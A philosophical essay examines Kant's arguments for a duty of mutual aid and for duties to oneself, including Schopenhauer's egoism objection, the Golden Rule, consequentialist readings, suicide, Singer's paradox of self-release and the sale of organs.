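Both versions of the argument mention the man's own future needs, and the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) thought this revealed that Kant was relying on self-interest. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), he points out that the universal law formula only tells us to look for a principle that we can will everyone to follow, so we still need a standard for what we can will. Schopenhauer thinks the only standard available is egoism. When I choose a law for everyone, I have to remember that others will sometimes apply it to me, so I choose justice and kindness because I would like to receive them, not because I want to practise them. He compares this with a miser who hears a fine sermon on charity and says that it almost makes him want to go begging.

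Schopenhauer finds the clearest evidence of self-interest in Kant's remark that others would be entitled to refuse the selfish man. He takes it to mean that moral obligation rests on reciprocity, so that I help you so you will help me. He says this would be a sensible basis for a state but cannot be the foundation of ethics. It would also make the categorical imperative hypothetical, since it would bind me only if I might need kindness myself. A man who trusts in his exceptional strength of mind and body, and never expects to suffer from others' injustice or hard-heartedness, could happily will that everyone act that way.

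Suppose that each act of help takes 1 unit of happiness from the helper and gives the other person 10. A rich and healthy man might expect to meet twenty people who need his help, and to need help himself only once. If everyone helps, he loses 20 and gains 10, so he would choose a law under which nobody helps. Someone who expects to need help as often as he gives it would choose a law under which everyone does. If Kant's test depended on self-interest in this way, rich and healthy people would have less of a duty to help than anyone else.

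The American philosopher Barbara Herman took up the charge in a 1984 article. According to two blog posts, *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012) and its companion, she does not think Schopenhauer crudely misreads the passage, but she objects that his reading turns helping others into a kind of insurance, so that how much a person ought to help depends on how likely he is to need help and how much risk he is willing to take.

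### What self-interest does in the test

The prosperous man's refusal to help does not cause everyone else to refuse. He can go on accepting help while giving none, especially if he keeps quiet about his principles. In the example above, he would gain 10 and lose nothing, which is better for him than either law. An egoist would therefore advise him to make an exception of himself, which Kant's test rules out.

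So the man's reason for giving up his maxim cannot be that he will lose the help of others. His wish for help enters the test only as something he already wills, like the borrower's wish for money. Kant asks whether the man's maxim, as a law for everyone, is consistent with that wish. If it is not, he ought to give up the maxim, even if he would benefit from keeping it, because he may act only on principles that he could will for everyone. Kant's remark about what others would be entitled to do fits this reading, since it concerns what they could justify to him, even if he is sure that they will never refuse.

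This answers Schopenhauer's claim that egoism is the motive for obeying the law, but not yet his claim that egoism determines what the law requires. If the verdict depends on whether a person happens to want help, the strong man can still will a world without it.

### The man who wants no help

Herman and Kleingeld both reply that Kant relies on something more than a preference. Kleingeld reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

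1. A rational being who wills an end also wills the necessary means to it, so far as these are in his power.
2. Human beings cannot predict what ends they will have or what means these will require.
3. They therefore will, in a general way, that the means to their future ends be available, including other people's help if they turn out to need it.
4. If everyone acted on the maxim of never helping, no such help would be available.
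5. So nobody can rationally will that this maxim become a universal law.

These steps do not require the ends to be selfish, since a doctor who wants to cure a disease in a distant country may need help as much as a man who wants to get rich. Herman adds that people's only means are their own powers, things, and the services of others. Because human powers are limited, nobody can be sure of never needing the services of others.

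The strong man could reply that he is prepared to take the risk. A motorist who leaves his spare tyre at home to save fuel wills to arrive but accepts a small chance that he won't, and we do not accuse him of contradicting himself. Herman answers that some ends matter more than anything a person could save by never helping. But people risk their lives for small conveniences, for example by driving to a shop they could walk to, so it is hard to show that every such gamble is irrational.

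Another way to deal with the gambler is to suppose that he does not know whether he is strong or weak. John Rawls used a "veil of ignorance" of this kind when he interpreted Kant's argument. Herman thinks that the veil only makes everyone cautious about risk, and that the argument is therefore still about prudence. *Herman and Mutual Aid (I)*, the earlier of the two blog posts, disputes this reading of Rawls, but if Rawls does appeal only to caution, he has not answered Schopenhauer.

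A harder case is a man who does not gamble, because he would gladly go without help even if he needed it. Herman imagines a Stoic who is prepared to give up any end he could achieve only with someone else's help. If he gets lost in the mountains, he will stop wanting to get home. He seems to satisfy the principle about ends and means, which on one reading requires a person either to take the necessary means or to give up the end.

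Herman replies that such a man must value his independence above everything else in every situation, and that he cannot control which situations he will face. He might even need someone's help to resist a temptation to give up his independence, in which case his policy would defeat itself. According to the earlier blog post, this reply is inconclusive, and it seems to show only that the Stoic might fail to live up to his ideal. Herman's more important reply is that there are ends a rational being cannot give up. She connects these with what Kant calls "true needs", which a person must satisfy to go on acting as a rational being. A man who has just had a stroke cannot adjust his ends to his situation, because without help he may soon be unable to have any ends.

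Kant's use of the phrase "true needs" gives Herman limited support. He says that each person must decide for himself what his true needs are, given his own way of feeling, and he equates them with the person's happiness (6:393). This doesn't sound like a list of things that every agent needs. Herman's argument may still be good, but it depends more on her account of agency than on this passage.

A determined Stoic could also accept the loss of his agency and say he would rather die than be rescued. Kleingeld calls the maxim of neither giving nor accepting help irrational, because the person sets ends while rejecting means that they may require. If he puts this maxim above his moral duties to himself and others, she thinks Kant would probably class it as a "passion", which Kant regards as a form of evil. But this last answer assumes that the Stoic would be breaking a duty to himself. Kant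 believes the Stoic has such a duty, but bases it on the humanity in the Stoic's own person, which goes beyond what the universal law test establishes here.

The reply to Schopenhauer therefore succeeds on the question of motive, and it gives almost every human being a reason to reject the maxim, whatever their chances of needing help. It is weaker against the gambler, and it fails against the consistent Stoic unless we bring in the value of humanity. It also makes the duty to help depend on facts about human beings, as Herman accepts. Rational beings who never needed one another would be subject to the categorical imperative but would have no duty of mutual aid. Kant similarly explains that people have this duty because they are "needy rational beings" whom nature has put together in one dwelling place.

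Herman's argument also covers less than Kant's duty. If the duty rests on what people need in order to act at all, helping a neighbour carry a sofa is usually kind but not required. But Kant says that we have a duty to adopt other people's happiness as an end (6:387–388), and the neighbour's happiness includes getting the sofa upstairs. Herman reads that passage as requiring only that we contribute to meeting people's true needs, but it appears to require a good deal more.

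### The Golden Rule

Schopenhauer concluded that Kant had found only a roundabout way of saying "do not do to another what you do not want done to yourself". Kant had already rejected this rule in a footnote (4:430n), where he calls it trivial and says that it follows from his own principle only with various restrictions. He complains that a criminal could use the rule against his judge, and he makes two other objections.

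One of Kant's objections to the Golden Rule is that it does not require us to help others, because many people would gladly agree to receive no help if this excused them from giving any. These people have the same attitude as Schopenhauer's strong man, so Kant knew about that attitude. He raised the objection only a few pages after he had argued from the prosperous man's wish for help. If his own argument depended on what a person happens to want, the objection would refute it too. This is a good reason to think he meant his argument to depend on what a rational being must will, as Herman and Kleingeld suggest, whether or not he succeeded in showing this.

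Kleingeld says that the Golden Rule tests actions against the preferences of the person applying it, whereas the universal law formula tests maxims and should give the same answer whoever applies it. A masochist and a misanthrope may therefore reach different conclusions from everyone else when they apply the Golden Rule. Someone who loves a fierce argument over dinner could use it to justify picking one with a shy guest. Mark Timmons thinks her account of the prosperous man still comes close to the Golden Rule, because she appeals to his desire to be helped. She answers that his maxim fails because he cannot will it as a law while willing the means to his ends, not because he would dislike the result.

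Kant also objects that the Golden Rule contains no duties to oneself. It tells us how to treat other people, so it cannot prohibit a man who lives alone from ruining his abilities with drink. It also depends on what we are willing to put up with, so if someone does not mind being humiliated, it gives him no reason not to humiliate others. Under the humanity formula, he would be wrong to accept or inflict such treatment, because humanity, his own or anyone else's, keeps its worth even when he stops caring about it.

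Kant is a little unfair to the Golden Rule, because he considers only its negative form. In the Gospels, Jesus tells people to do to others what they would want others to do to them (Matthew 7:12), and this positive form requires most of us to help. But it still does not require someone who wants no help to give any, and it does not cover what we owe ourselves.

### Making other people's ends one's own

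Kant's second argument for helping others, which uses the humanity formula, does not mention the helper's needs (4:430). All human beings have their own happiness as a natural end. Humanity could survive if nobody contributed to anyone else's happiness, as long as nobody deliberately took anything away from it. But Kant says this would agree only negatively with humanity as an end in itself. For the thought that another person is an end in itself to have its full effect on me, his ends must also be mine as far as possible.

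The argument makes more sense if we remember that humanity is the capacity to set and pursue ends. If I respect this capacity in a stranded motorist, I cannot be indifferent to whether she gets where she is going, even if I will never break down myself. A Stoic who would rather walk forty miles than accept a lift still has no reason to think that her journey does not matter. The second argument is therefore a better answer to Schopenhauer than the first, although it relies on the worth of humanity, which Kant has more trouble establishing.

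Most people's ends come from their inclinations, so it is not obvious why respect for their reason should require us to serve their tastes. A Kantian can reply that an inclination becomes an end only when a person decides to pursue it, and that this decision is an exercise of her humanity. This explains why her ends deserve some attention but not how much, and someone could respect her choices simply by staying out of her way. Kant's claim that respect must have its "full effect" goes further, and he doesn't defend it in the passage.

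Schopenhauer disliked the language of this formula too. He thought an end must be somebody's end, so that "end in itself" makes no more sense than "uncle in itself". Kant can answer that he means something that limits what we may do, not only something we want to bring about. But Schopenhauer also credited the formula with describing egoism well. He imagines a man who is fleeing from enemies and asks a pedlar for a way of escape. The pedlar, who sees him only as a possible customer, replies by asking whether he needs any wares. Schopenhauer thought that real sympathy for people, which he made the basis of ethics, consists in treating them as ends in Kant's sense.

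The words "as far as possible" allow for limits. I cannot adopt a burglar's end of getting into my neighbour's house, because it conflicts with my other duties, and I cannot adopt everyone's ends at once. Kant says that we ought to give up part of our welfare for others without expecting a return, but that nobody can fix exactly how much (6:393). He adds that a maxim of sacrificing one's own true needs to make others happy would conflict with itself as a universal law. Whether a person also has a duty to promote his own happiness is a separate question.

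The ends must also be the other person's own. Kant asks whether a landowner is a benefactor if he takes away a serf's freedom and then looks after him according to his own idea of what will make the serf happy. He answers that we can benefit people only according to their own concepts of happiness, except for children and the mentally deranged. He adds that the rich are often able to help because an unjust government has favoured them over others, and asks whether what they give to the poor deserves to be called beneficence. The prosperous man says he takes nothing from anyone, but this may not be true if he owes his wealth to such favours.

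### Whether we must promote the greatest good

If I should make everyone's ends my own, it may seem that I should try to satisfy as many of them as possible. Several philosophers have argued from this that Kant's principle leads to some form of consequentialism, the view that right actions or rules are those with the best results.

John Stuart Mill thought in *Utilitarianism* that Kant's principle could have meaning only if it told us to follow a rule that all rational beings could adopt "with benefit to their collective interest". The British philosopher R. M. Hare went further in *Could Kant Have Been a Utilitarian?* (1993). He argued that if I treat other people's ends as seriously as my own, I have to weigh them impartially when they conflict, as a utilitarian does. In effect, Hare repaired the Golden Rule by asking us to imagine ourselves in the position of everyone affected, so that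 a judge would consider future victims as well as the criminal.

David Cummiskey argued in *Kantian Consequentialism* (1996) that if rational nature has a worth above everything else, we have reason to protect and promote it wherever it exists. He ranked rational capacities above happiness, so he held that no amount of entertainment could justify killing someone, but that it could be right to sacrifice one person to save several others. A Kantian will object that the person sacrificed has dignity and cannot be replaced. Cummiskey replied that the same is true of each person who would otherwise die, so dignity alone does not require us to let them die.

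The difference matters even when nobody's life is at stake. Suppose the lying borrower wants the money for two starving families, who need it far more than the lender does. If only the results count, and nobody will find out, he may have a duty to lie. On Kant's view, he uses the lender merely as a means whatever he does with the money. The duty to help the families is a duty to adopt an end, and he may pursue that end only through permissible maxims. The two views also differ on how much the prosperous man must give. If he must maximise the satisfaction of everyone's ends, he has to keep giving until another gift would harm him as much as it helped others. Kant requires him to give up some of his welfare, but lets him pursue projects that matter only to him.

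These readings are therefore hard to accept as interpretations of Kant. Mill replaces the question of what a person can will with the question of what would benefit everyone. Hare uses Kant's sentence about other people's ends but leaves out the limit that comes with it, which is that we must think of humanity first of all as something we may never act against (4:437). Cummiskey recognises that Kant believed in such limits, but argues that Kant's premises do not support them. This challenge is more serious, because an argument that humanity has absolute worth does not by itself settle whether we should respect that worth in each person or protect as much of it as we can.

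Kantians can answer that this worth belongs to beings who set their own ends, and who therefore have a say in how others use them. If a surgeon kills a healthy man for his organs, the surgeon cannot justify the killing to him by saying that five other people also have dignity, because the man never agreed to be the means of saving them. This answer fits Kant's explanation of why the lying promise is wrong, and it seems to capture something that a count of lives leaves out. But it assumes that respecting a person's authority over himself comes before protecting other people's lives, which is what Cummiskey wanted Kantians to prove.

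### The economists' "Kantian" rule

Some economists name a rule after Kant that is closer to what Schopenhauer described. Suppose two farmers each have to decide whether to help with the other's harvest. The table shows the payoffs for one farmer, and the other's are the same.

| | The neighbour helps | The neighbour refuses |
|---|---|---|
| He helps | 3 | 0 |
| He refuses | 5 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If his neighbour helps, the farmer gets 5 by refusing and 3 by helping. If his neighbour refuses, he gets 1 by refusing and 0 by helping. So he does better by refusing in either case. But his neighbour can reason the same way, and then each gets 1 when they could both have had 3.

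In *How We Cooperate* (2019), the American economist John Roemer describes people who instead ask which action they would most like everyone to take. A farmer who reasons this way compares the 3 he gets if both farmers help with the 1 he gets if both refuse, so he helps. His neighbour does the same, and they both get 3. Neither needs to feel sympathy for the other. Roemer uses this rule to explain how people cooperate when each could gain by leaving the work to others.

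Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) studied people who follow such a rule only in part. They give some weight *k*, between 0 and 1, to what they would get if the other person acted as they do, and the remaining weight to what they will actually get. If his neighbour helps, the farmer values helping at 3 and refusing at 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 5 − 4*k*, so he helps if *k* is more than one half. If his neighbour refuses, he values helping at 3*k* and refusing at 1, so he helps if *k* is more than one third. A farmer with a weight of 0.4 would therefore help a neighbour who refuses to help him, but not one who helps. Alger and Weibull showed that evolution can favour partly "Kantian" preferences when people tend to interact with others like themselves.

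The rule resembles Kant's because the farmer imagines everyone acting as he does. But he prefers a world where everyone helps only because his own payoff there is 3 rather than 1. Kant does not tell people to choose the universal law that would benefit them most, and his objection to the lying promise would stand even if the liar did well in a world of liars.

The two farmers are in identical positions, so the common rule that is best for one is also best for the other. When people's positions differ, the economists' question can have different answers for different people. The rich and healthy man who would help twenty people and need help once loses 10 if everyone helps and nothing if everyone refuses. If he asked only which law would be best for him, he would choose universal refusal, which Kant says he cannot will.

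## The wish to die and wrongs to oneself

The first of Kant's four examples (4:421–422) concerns a duty to oneself, whereas the borrower and the prosperous man have duties to other people. A long run of misfortunes has left a man hopeless and weary of life, but he can still reason, and he asks whether ending his life would violate a duty to himself. His maxim, which Kant says he adopts from self-love, is to shorten his life when living longer is likely to bring more ill than pleasure.

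Kant thinks the man would be wrong to choose death even if the pain he avoided really would outweigh the pleasure he lost. He never says that the man has miscalculated. If Kant is right, a duty to oneself can't simply be a duty to look after one's own benefit.

The man in the example is calm enough to examine his own principle, but many people who wish to die are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* warns that blaming someone who acts in despair may be unfair and may make things worse, even if people owe it to themselves to stay alive. Kant is asking whether a principle is sound, not how to treat a person who is suffering.

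### The natural purpose of self-love

Under the universal law formula, Kant asks whether the maxim could be a law of nature. If it were, self-love would lead everyone to end their lives whenever their prospects became bad enough. But Kant says the function of self-love is to make us further life. A nature in which this feeling also destroyed life would contradict itself and could not last. He concludes that the maxim cannot even be thought of as a law, so the duty not to act on it is perfect.

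Few readers accept this argument. Paul Guyer calls it "peculiar and not very convincing", and Thomas Hill deliberately left it out of his essay on suicide. It differs from the argument against the lying promise, where the borrower's plan depends on other people's honesty. As *About the Groundwork* observes, it is hard to see why the weary man would mind if everyone in his position did the same. He wants to avoid a painful future, and he would still avoid it in a world where everyone acted on his maxim. So there is no contradiction on Korsgaard's practical reading, under which a maxim is contradictory if it would defeat its own purpose when everyone acted on it.

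A contradiction appears only if self-love has a natural purpose that the man must respect, and he may not believe that feelings have purposes. Even if they do, the same feeling could have opposite effects in different conditions. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm, without contradiction. Self-love might likewise lead people to preserve their lives in most conditions and give them up in a few. Such a nature could last indefinitely if most people found life worth living for long enough to raise children.

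The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* finds that Kant is relying here on natural law, a tradition that derives duties from the purposes nature has given to our capacities. He reasons the same way when he condemns sex between people of the same sex as "unnatural" (6:277), without asking what they have chosen. Readers who reject that argument have reason to be suspicious of this one. Even if this argument worked, it would rule out only the weary man's maxim. Wood points out in his notes to the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that it would not establish a general duty to refrain from suicide.

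Timmermann (2006), in *Kantian Duties to the Self, Explained and Defended*, tries to rescue the argument by suggesting that the man should ask whether he could will his maxim to hold at all times, not whether everyone could adopt it. A smoker may judge that the pleasure of each cigarette outweighs its tiny risk, but he can't will to smoke on that principle throughout his life, because doing so would ruin his health. Similarly, if the weary man had always followed his maxim, he would probably have died during some earlier hardship and could not act on it now. But the maxim applies only if the rest of his life promises more ill than pleasure, so it would not have led him to die during a hardship that good years followed, unless he misjudged his future.

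In *No King and No Torture*, Uleman starts from what a law needs to have a hold on people rather than from natural purposes. Uleman argues that people who lived by the maxim would be moved neither by the value of free rational willing nor by the ordinary attachments that make them prudent, so a community under moral law could not survive. This is closer to the spirit of the formula. But the weary man is willing to die only when his prospects are bad, and most people in the imagined world would still have plenty to lose. The argument also seems to explain a duty to the community, when he was asking about his duty to himself.

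Alvaro, in *God and Kant's Suicide Maxim*, thinks the argument succeeds if we understand nature as created by God to preserve itself. This would explain why the man has to respect nature's purposes. But Kant says that the foundations of morals must be free of theology (4:410), so Kant could not use this premise without giving up a central claim of the *Groundwork*.

### Using oneself merely as a means

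Under the humanity formula, Kant says that the man would be using his own person merely as a means to keep his condition bearable until the end of his life (4:429). Kant seems to mean that the man treats his existence as a tool for producing comfort, to be thrown away when it stops working. We can treat a coat this way, but a person's worth does not depend on how pleasant his life is, so Kant thinks the man may not decide whether to go on living by asking whether his life is still comfortable enough.

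In the Doctrine of Virtue (6:422–423), Kant sets aside what a man may owe to his family, his fellow citizens or God, and asks whether he must preserve his life simply because he is a person. He answers that someone who destroys the subject of morality in his own person removes morality itself from the world, as far as he can. If he does so for some end he happens to have, he disposes of himself as a mere means and degrades the humanity in his person. The Stoics thought a wise man could leave life as calmly as he would leave a smoky room. Kant replies that someone with the strength not to fear death has found something in himself he values more than life, which gives him all the more reason not to destroy himself.

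Kant does not claim that we must live as long as possible. In his lectures on ethics, excerpted in The Ethics of Suicide's *Immanuel Kant*, he says that "life is not to be highly regarded for its own sake". For Kant, a soldier who runs away to save himself is a coward, and one who dies defending his comrades has done nothing wrong. A man may have his foot amputated to save his life, because he is disposing of part of his body to preserve his person. A heavy drinker may be to blame for his own early death, but Kant does not call this suicide, because the drinker did not intend to die.

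Paul Edwards, in Philosophy Now's *Kant On Suicide*, objects that a person who decides to end pointless and perhaps degrading suffering has not turned himself into a thing. He also points out that morality does not disappear from the world when one person dies, because other people go on acting morally, just as they do after someone dies naturally or in battle. Kant could answer that he thinks of humanity mainly as something we must never act against, so his argument does not depend on how many moral agents remain. This is probably his best answer, but then his remark about removing morality from the world adds little. He still has to explain why a person who ends his own suffering acts against humanity when a soldier who dies in battle does not.

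The comparison with the lying promise creates another difficulty. The borrower wrongs the lender because the lender cannot agree to the borrower's plan. But the weary man knows his own plan and agrees to it. If someone is used merely as a means only when he cannot consent, the weary man does not use himself merely as a means. Kant must therefore think that a person's worth limits what he may do to himself even with his own agreement.

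The American philosopher David Velleman defended this idea in 1999, arguing that people who speak of a right to die often overlook a value in each of us that we have to live up to, and that we should not treat ourselves merely as means to a good time. Frances Kamm, another American philosopher, thinks that a person with good reasons for choosing death, such as unbearable pain that has taken over her life, should be free to "decline the honor of being a person". Velleman's point is strongest against someone who thinks his life is worthless as soon as it stops being enjoyable, and weaker against a patient who values her life highly and has concluded after long reflection that only pain and confusion remain.

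Her case is difficult for Kant because he defines humanity as the capacity to set ends and act on reasons, and we respect that capacity partly by taking people's considered decisions seriously. When the patient decides to die, she uses the capacity that the ban is supposed to protect. Kant could reply that she may not use this capacity to destroy it, since he says in the lectures that using freedom to destroy itself is self-contradictory. But if her illness will soon destroy her ability to reason anyway, she can't preserve it by staying alive. The American philosopher Paul Schofield asks whether reason would still require such a person to stay alive and, if it did, why she could not release herself from the requirement.

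Kant was less certain about particular cases than his general statements suggest. After the passage in the Doctrine of Virtue, he lists several questions and leaves them open (6:423–424). One concerns a man who has caught rabies from a dog bite and kills himself for fear of harming others in his madness. Another concerns a king who went to war prepared to kill himself if captured, presumably so that nobody could use him to extort harmful terms from his country. The Ethics of Suicide identifies this king as Frederick the Great. Neither man acts on the weary man's maxim, because neither is weighing his own pleasure against his own pain.

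Hill takes a more moderate position. He thinks suicide can sometimes show that a person does not properly value his own humanity, but he does not call it a violation of duty. This keeps the most convincing part of Kant's argument, that a person's worth does not depend on how much he enjoys life. The argument does not establish an absolute ban, and it is least persuasive when a dying patient has made a considered choice.

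### Owing something to oneself

So far we have assumed that people can have duties to themselves. Many philosophers doubt this, and they object not only to Kant's examples but to the idea itself.

Nobody disputes that some duties concern oneself but are owed to others. Timmermann gives the example of a pilot, who owes it to her passengers to stay sober before a flight. If the weary man has small children, he may likewise have a duty to them to stay alive. Aristotle thought that a person who takes his own life wrongs the state but not himself, since nobody willingly suffers injustice. Timmermann suggests looking for a real duty to oneself among those that would still apply to someone alone on a desert island.

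Such a duty would also have to differ from prudence. In his lectures, Kant says that duties to oneself have nothing to do with well-being or earthly happiness (27:341). He says that we morally disapprove even of a drunkard who harms nobody else and is too robust to harm himself. Utilitarians who accept duties to oneself understand them in almost the opposite way, as duties to promote one's own well-being. On their view, the weary man might have no duty to himself to stay alive if he was right about his future.

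Kant opens the *Doctrine of the elements of ethics* (1996 translation), the main part of the Doctrine of Virtue, by admitting that the idea of a duty to oneself seems contradictory (6:417). If I have a duty to myself, I am both the one who binds and the one who is bound, so I seem to be active and passive in the same respect. Kant adds that a person who imposes an obligation can always release the other person from it. If both are the same person, he can release himself whenever he likes, so he was never bound.

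Kant's solution relies on the two standpoints from his argument about freedom (6:418). He calls the human being *homo phaenomenon* as a creature of the senses, and *homo noumenon* as a free being who can bind himself through reason. When the weary man asks about his duty, his reason binds the part of him that makes choices and is influenced by pain and pleasure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* doubts that we need two selves to explain how someone can be both active and passive. A man can pinch himself without being two people. The problem of release is harder, and Kant never explicitly returns to it. Davies, in *Duties to self in § 2 of Kant's Doctrine of Virtue*, reconstructs an answer for him. A creditor may cancel a debt out of pity even though he needs the money for his own mortgage. He ought not to do this, but the debtor is still free. If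 I owe a duty to my own reason, however, I cannot cancel it out of pity or fear, because reason does not act on inclinations. The weary man therefore cannot release himself merely because he wants to.

This answer explains why the man cannot release himself from his duty just by wishing to. But if one side of him owes a duty to the other, it is unclear whether he, as a whole person, owes anything to himself. The answer also leaves open whether reason could ever release him for a good moral purpose. Davies thinks Kant would probably say no, but that the paradox would not return even if he said yes, since the man still could not escape his duty at will.

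### Without duties to oneself, no duties at all

Between stating the paradox and solving it, Kant claims that if there were no duties to oneself, there would be no duties at all (6:417–418). He argues that I can recognise an obligation to others only by putting myself under obligation, because the law that binds me comes from my own practical reason.

Timmermann considers and rejects several ways of understanding this. Kant can't mean that every duty I have is mine and is therefore a duty to myself, which would be like arguing that all my actions are selfish because they are all mine. Nor can he mean that we should carry out our duties to ourselves before our duties to others, since it makes no sense to refrain from suicide first and from stealing afterwards. He might mean that we need self-discipline to treat others well, but then self-discipline would be only a means of fulfilling our duties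 to others.

Timmermann himself suggests that Kant thinks we owe a duty to whoever makes the law. Since each person's own reason makes the moral law, each of us owes every duty to himself, and some to other people as well. The shopkeeper's customers have a right to a fair price but not to his acting from an honest motive, which he owes to himself.

Davies objects that this confuses the source of a duty with the person to whom one owes it. If Anna promises to meet Ben for lunch, her own reason may bind her to keep the promise, but she owes that duty to Ben. If people owed their duties only to the lawgiver, and each person were his own lawgiver, nobody would owe anything to anyone else. Timmermann can reply that Anna owes the duty to both herself and Ben, but then he needs to explain how she comes to owe it to Ben.

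On Davies's reading, Kant is only defending duties to oneself against the objection that they are contradictory because they require a person to bind himself. Kant answers that all duties require this, including duties to others, so anyone who rejects duties to oneself for this reason must reject every other duty. This reading fits the passage better, because Kant is then answering the problem he has just raised. It also makes his claim more modest, since it would not show that duties to oneself are more fundamental than duties to others, or that the weary man has a particular duty to stay alive.

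### Singer's argument

The American philosopher Marcus Singer gave the paradox its modern form in 1959. Suppose that you owe me $5. I can tell you to forget about it, and then you owe me nothing. Now suppose that I owe myself $5. I could cancel this debt at any moment, so it is hard to see how it could ever bind me. Singer's argument has three premises:

1. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against him.
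2. Anyone who has a right against a person can give it up and release that person from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

If I had a duty to myself, then by the first premise I would have a right against myself, and by the second I could release myself from the duty, which contradicts the third. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself. He thought that saying someone owes it to himself to take a holiday is only an emphatic way of saying that he has every right to take one and would be foolish not to.

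On this view, the weary man might wrong his family or behave foolishly, but he could not wrong himself. This removes the paradox, but it also removes much of ordinary moral thought. The philosopher Anita Allen asks why we should suppose that people don't mean it when they say they owe things to themselves. Servility raises this issue most directly. Many people think it wrong, and not just imprudent, to debase oneself for a little money or to accept humiliation to fit in. Singer can say that they are mistaken, but his translation does not capture what they believe.

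### Duties that nobody can waive

Most philosophers who defend duties to oneself deny that people can release themselves from them. Kantians usually rely on Kant's distinction between juridical duties, which others can enforce, and duties that also require the right motive. A lender can demand his money or cancel the debt. But nobody can release me from the duty to care about my neighbours for their own sake, because my neighbours can't choose to stop mattering. On this view, duties to oneself are of the same kind and don't give a person a right he could waive.

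Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, thinks this concedes too much to Singer. If nobody can demand or enforce a duty, he says, it is more like advice about what to value. His point about enforcement is a weak objection to Kant, whose definition of a perfect duty does not include it. But Muñoz is right that Kantians should explain what it means to *owe* something to oneself, not just show that one has good reasons to respect oneself.

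Timmermann questions the assumption that one can always release someone from a duty. If a man begs you to enslave him, he may not have the moral power to make this permissible. If he has a duty to himself to remain free, he cannot properly release you from your duty to leave him free. So Timmermann thinks Singer begs the question, because a person can always release himself only if he has no duty to himself that prevents it. As Timmermann admits, this does not prove that there are such duties, only that Singer has not ruled them out.

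Schofield gives a different explanation of why a person can't always release himself from a duty to himself. A young smoker's future self, who will have lung cancer, could reasonably demand that she smoke less now. She cannot waive this demand today, because she does not yet have the point of view from which her future self would make it. She therefore owes it to herself to stop, even though she is one person throughout her life.

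Muñoz objects that this would rule out sensible sacrifices. Someone who agrees to have her wisdom teeth out will be groggy and sore this afternoon, and she cannot yet speak for her later self. But she does nothing wrong, since the operation spares her worse pain later. Schofield's account also has trouble with the weary man. If he ends his life, there will be no later point of view from which he could complain. We can imagine the self he would have become, but that self will never exist.

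### Releasing oneself

Muñoz accepts Singer's link between duties and release but rejects his third premise. He thinks that we can release ourselves from some duties, but that they bind us until we do. Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign who can repeal the laws is not subject to them, because "he is free, that can be free when he will". The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that a law binds the sovereign until he repeals it.

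Muñoz tests Hobbes's principle by writing it in deontic logic, the logic of permission and obligation. If ◊ means "it is permissible that", the principle becomes:

◊◊p → ◊p

In words, if it is permissible to make an act permissible, then the act is already permissible. This is false. Suppose you may ask your neighbour Carol to lend you her bicycle, and may ride it if she agrees. It does not follow that you may ride it without asking. So there is no logical contradiction in a duty that you could escape but have not yet escaped.

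A duty like this may still seem pointless, since complying with it never requires you to give up anything you want. Muñoz admits that it gives you no reason to comply, but argues that some duties to other people are the same. Suppose you have promised to collect a friend from the airport and know that she would gladly let you off if you rang. Your promise is a reason not to leave her stranded without asking, but not a reason to drive there instead of ringing. He bases this on the principle that a reason against doing something cannot depend for its force on your not doing it. Your duty to drive would disappear if you decided to ring, so it cannot be a reason against ringing.

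Schofield replies that a duty which never constrains anyone is not worth calling a duty. The reply has some force, because if every choice to harm oneself counted as a release from the duty, nobody could ever wrong himself. But release need not be automatic. A surgeon needs consent that is informed, voluntary and competent, and a person's permission to himself might have to meet the same standard. The philosopher Yuliya Kanygina describes Linda, a diabetic who talks herself into eating cake although she knows the risks. Her decision is weak-willed and careless, so it may not release her from a duty to look after her health. Muñoz also suggests that some duties, whether to oneself or to others, may be too important to waive for trivial reasons.

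This approach plausibly distinguishes between people who wish to die. Someone who decides in confusion or sudden despair has not validly released himself, while a terminally ill patient who has considered the decision carefully perhaps has. Kant would not accept this, because he holds that the weary man must respect his own humanity even after careful thought. Muñoz leaves more to the man's judgement. He shows how duties to oneself are possible, but he does not say in detail which ones we have or when we can waive them, so he does not settle what the weary man owes himself.

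### Selling a tooth or a kidney

Kant applies his view of the body to cases in which nobody dies (6:423). He counts it as partial self-murder to give away or sell a tooth to be planted in someone else's jaw, or to have oneself castrated to make an easier living as a singer. Kant allows a person to have a diseased organ removed if it endangers his life. A person may also cut his hair, which is a part of the body but not an organ, though Kant adds that selling it is "not entirely free from blame".

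The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Kant gives people little say over their own bodies. If they may not sell parts of their bodies, it is unclear why they may sell their labour, which also uses the body and can strain it. A nurse who takes caffeine pills to get through night shifts, for example, is using her body for pay. The encyclopedia also objects that it is unclear why cutting one's hair for money is worse than cutting it to look better. Kant could answer that the nurse sells only the use of her powers for a time, whereas someone who sells a tooth permanently gives up part of himself. But this does not explain why Kant also blames people for selling their hair, which grows back.

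The same questions arise today about selling kidneys. A healthy person can usually live with one kidney, and a patient whose kidneys have failed may die without a transplant. Suppose a woman in debt wants to sell a kidney to such a patient. If she understands the operation and accepts the risk, he does not deceive her as the borrower deceives the lender. Her own benefit is a reason for the sale, so a Kantian who thinks she would wrong herself must appeal to her humanity.

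One possible argument against the sale uses Kant's contrast between price and dignity. Her person has no equivalent, yet she treats part of it as something she can exchange for money. The obvious reply is that a kidney is not a person. After the operation she can still set ends and act on reasons, and with her debts paid she may be able to pursue more ends than before. In his lectures, Kant himself says that we may dispose of what belongs to our person but not of our person itself (27:343). He evidently thinks we may not dispose of our organs, but this does not follow from the value of humanity alone.

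Kant's ban also covers gifts. If it applied to kidneys as it does to teeth, a woman who gave a kidney to her dying brother would wrong herself, yet most people would admire her. A Kantian could allow the gift because of its purpose and still object to selling for profit. But then losing the organ no longer makes the sale wrong, and we need a separate objection to the money. That objection would also have to cover a woman who sells her kidney to pay for her brother's treatment.

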